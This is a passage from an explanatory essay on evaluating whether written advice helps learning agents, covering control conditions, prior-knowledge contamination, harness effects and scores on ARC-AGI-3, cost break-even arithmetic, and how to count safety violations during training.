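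Suppose that the agent in the dragon game, where fire and ice are equally likely to be the right sword, now fights the same dragon ten times. The table gives the percentage of fights that different agents would win on average:

| Agent | Correct text | No text | Shuffled text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text and learns from each fight | 100 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Reads the text but never learns from a fight | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
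| Ignores the text but learns from each fight | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Knows the weakness already and ignores the text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that ignores the words gets the same result in every column. The best agent's results are also nearly the same across columns, because it no longer needs the text after losing one fight. A test with few runs could easily miss its 5-point gain. In the first fight alone, however, its win rates across the columns are 100, 50, 50 and 0 per cent, so an evaluator should report the first attempt separately.

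Shuffling texts between games works as a control only if the rules vary enough from game to game. If dragons are weak to fire in nine games out of ten, a text taken from another game is still right 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If shuffled text helps as much as correct text, the gain must come from something all the texts share, such as a remark that swords kill dragons.

*ARC* (2026), a paper on training LM agents that is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games discussed below, ran part of this test on the benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench. The trained agent averaged 39.85 with matching strategy hints, 39.58 with random ones and 41.73 with none, so the hints didn't improve its average performance after training. They may still have helped during training, but testing that would require a second agent for comparison. Matching hints also helped in one set of airline tasks and hurt in another,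 which the average hides. An agent that ignored the hints would have shown no consistent difference in either set.

Huang and colleagues' language rewards worked better than plain PPO but worse than a curiosity bonus, so a test also needs a strong exploration method for comparison. An agent given the true rules provides the upper limit. If an agent wins 30 per cent of games without text, 45 per cent with advice and 60 per cent with the true rules, the advice has produced half the gain that perfect information would.

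Knowing the true rules is not always enough to win a game. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based games whose rules players have to discover, includes one that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat even when given the rules. Advice about the rules can't be expected to win such a game, so the game is a poor test of whether an agent can use advice. The form of the rules also matters. Colas and colleagues' oracle receives them as a program it can run, while an LM receives them as text and may misread them.

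### What the agent already knew

An LM's pretraining data may include text about a published game, so an LM agent may play the game well even without its manual. Suppose an LM agent with the manual wins 80 per cent of the time and an agent without an LM wins 20 per cent. If the LM agent would have won 70 per cent without the manual, the manual accounts for only 10 of the 60 percentage points between them.

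The evaluator can check this by renaming everything in the game and testing again:

| Version of the game | Without manual | With manual | Gain from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published names | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Invented names | 20% | 65% | 45 points |

In this made-up case, the agent reads the manual well but has little need to read it in the published game. Without the second row, an evaluator would have overrated the manual in one comparison and underrated the agent's reading in the other. The new names also keep the agent from using legitimate common sense, such as knowing that a key opens a door, so the 50-point drop without the manual reflects the loss of both its memory of this game and its general knowledge of games.

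Prior knowledge can be hard to notice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize Foundation's older puzzles, which are grids of numbers that human players see as colours. The Foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers and didn't name the benchmark, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's colour code. The Foundation concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data. The example shows that the model was familiar with the benchmark, but not how much that affected its score.

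Testing a model on a new game only partly rules out prior knowledge, because the model may have read about similar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the model could have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. Games with invented rules that contradict the usual ones, such as some in *Learn2Play Bench*, are a stricter test.

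The people who build an agent can also put knowledge of a game into it. An LM agent needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at three games, then tested the harnesses on others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 without such a harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, the model scored 0 both with and without the harness. These results mainly show that the benefit of a harness varies greatly between games. The Foundation presents them as a difference between games the researchers had seen and games they hadn't, but neither game is among the three it lists as targets.

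### ARC-AGI-3: new games without instructions

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to exclude prior knowledge. It consists of 135 small puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can select a cell. In the official test, the agent is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning or what any key does.

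The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and no conventions such as green for "go". They assume that players understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. To check that two games differ enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games are probably too similar. Only 25 games are public. The Foundation uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

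An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes, a, compared with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In the Foundation's example of a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an agent that finishes only the first level, at human speed, scores 6.7 per cent. It would average 0.5 per cent by doing this in one game out of 13 and scoring zero in the others.

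| Model | Month in 2026 | Harness | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not stated | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | Not stated | 99.1% |
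| GPT-6.2 | November | Not stated | 100.0% |

The first score is the one the Foundation published in April. In March, the best score was 0.37 per cent and the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April, the baseline was roughly the median player among those who finished the level.

The two scores for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries over only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent. That matches the Provider Adapter score, so the November scores probably come from similar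 settings and shouldn't be compared with the Standard score of 62.7.

Memory affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support this finding.

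### What the scores say about learning and advice

Some LMs can now learn from interaction. Many had concluded that LMs couldn't, based on results like those from Colas and colleagues' ten games, where the LM-only agent never got past one level. With the Provider Adapter, however, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, in games nobody had explained to it. ARC Prize says it had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI.

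The harness contributed to some of the old failures. An agent that forgets its conclusions after every move will look unable to learn, even if its model could learn with a better memory. Better memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because Astra still scored far above earlier models with the Standard harness.

*Schema* (2026) makes the same argument from the public games. Its agent writes programs that model each game, and it finished all 25 with either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With their usual coding tools, the same models finished 14 and 15. But results on the public games are weak evidence because anyone can study the games in advance. The Foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying recorded human play.

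Hidden games are a safer test, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The Decoder notes that Anthropic didn't explain Opus 5's jump to 30.2 per cent and considers targeted training a plausible factor. It also reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Smaller models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.8 per cent in October. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would handle robots, chance events or open-ended work.

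It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from seeing the board. *DiG-bench* turned five of the public games into text and no longer found that people needed fewer steps than the model. The Foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could nearly solve a game from the same frames once it had a suitable harness. The two findings are hard to compare because the text versions couldn't exactly reproduce the logic of some spatial puzzles.

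Every agent in the official test plays without advice, so these scores fill only the "no text" column and don't measure the benefit of advice. Astra writes notes to itself, but they contain only what it has learned by playing.

Some unofficial scores come from agents that were given a little advice, without a separate condition to test its effect. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the agent starts with a written description of the games, from which it learns that later levels usually build on earlier ones, that the same actions always lead to the same result, and that it should use as few actions as possible. A player in the official test has to discover or guess these things. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, as ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format, but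 allowing general settings that any customer can use. A test of whether advice helps can still include such a description, as long as every condition includes it.

An evaluator could use ARC-AGI-3 to test whether advice helps by giving some agents the rules of their game, some the rules of another game and some no rules. The best models already finish almost all of the benchmark, so the evaluator would have to compare how many actions agents take or use a weaker model. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects recordings of people thinking aloud as they play these games. Their remarks could serve as realistic advice because they would be partial and sometimes wrong.

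### When learning to read pays off

Suppose that text cuts the practice an agent needs in each new game from 50,000 steps to 20,000, but that the agent first spent 10 million steps learning to read. It saves 30,000 steps per game, so it breaks even after

10,000,000 / 30,000 = 333.3 games

and comes out ahead from the 334th game on. Over 100 games it uses 12 million steps in total, while an agent without text uses 5 million. Over 1,000 games it uses 30 million against 50 million. A paper that reports only the practice in each new game would show a saving of 60 per cent in both cases.

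Writing the text and querying the LM also cost money. Suppose simulated steps cost 1 cent per thousand, so learning to read costs 100 dollars and the text saves 30 cents per game. If a person needs 5 dollars' worth of time to write the text for each game and the LM queries cost 10 cents, the agent never breaks even. If 100 agents share each text, the writing costs 5 cents per agent, the net saving is 15 cents per game, and the agent breaks even after 667 games. Now suppose the agent learns to read in simulation but then works on a real robot that takes one step per second and costs 10 dollars an hour. The 30,000 steps saved per task are worth about 83 dollars, so the agent breaks even by the second task, even if no other agent shares the text. This assumes that what the agent learned in simulation carries over to the robot.

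Papers often leave out human work when they report the resources a method used. Hanjie and colleagues paid crowd workers for thousands of descriptions, and Huang and colleagues needed 5,000 annotated clips. The time an adviser spent practicing the game also counts, unless the adviser would have played anyway.

LM queries can be expensive even when an agent needs few steps. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, about 340 dollars per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars per game attempted, plus a bonus for each one completed. In the Standard runs, Astra cost more at low reasoning effort (38,166 dollars for a score of 17.5 per cent) than at maximum effort (26,098 dollars for 62.7 per cent). Cost per solved game is therefore more informative than cost per query.

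### Violations over the whole of training

To measure safety, the evaluator should count every violation from the first step of training to the last. The evaluator should also report the rate per 1,000 steps, because the total depends on how long training lasts. If an agent breaks a limit once per 1,000 steps with or without text, and text cuts its training from 50,000 steps to 20,000, the total falls from 50 violations to 20, but the unchanged rate shows that the agent is no more careful than before. The total is still useful, since shorter training also benefits people near the robot.

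A mean can hide a disaster. Take two methods with ten training runs each:

| Method | Violations in each run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 in all ten | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 in nine runs, 150 in one | 16.8 | 150 |

B has the lower mean, but most people would rather stand next to A. Text makes this kind of spread more likely, because a correct warning prevents nearly all contact with a hazard, while a misread one can send the agent into it. So the report should give the result of the worst run, or the average of the worst tenth if there are many runs, and identify the text the agent had read in those runs.

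Evaluators need a fair number of runs to find the bad ones. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, an evaluator with five runs will see none of these failures 59 per cent of the time. With 30 runs, the chance falls to 4 per cent. The runs with false text also belong in the safety results, because they show how many violations an agent commits before it stops acting on a sentence such as "yellow is safe".

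Efficiency is a poor substitute for this count. The Foundation argues that fewer actions in ARC-AGI-3 also mean less exposure to hazards, which is probably true on average. But losing a life adds only the wasted actions and one restart to an agent's total, so an agent could die often, learn quickly from it and still get a high score.
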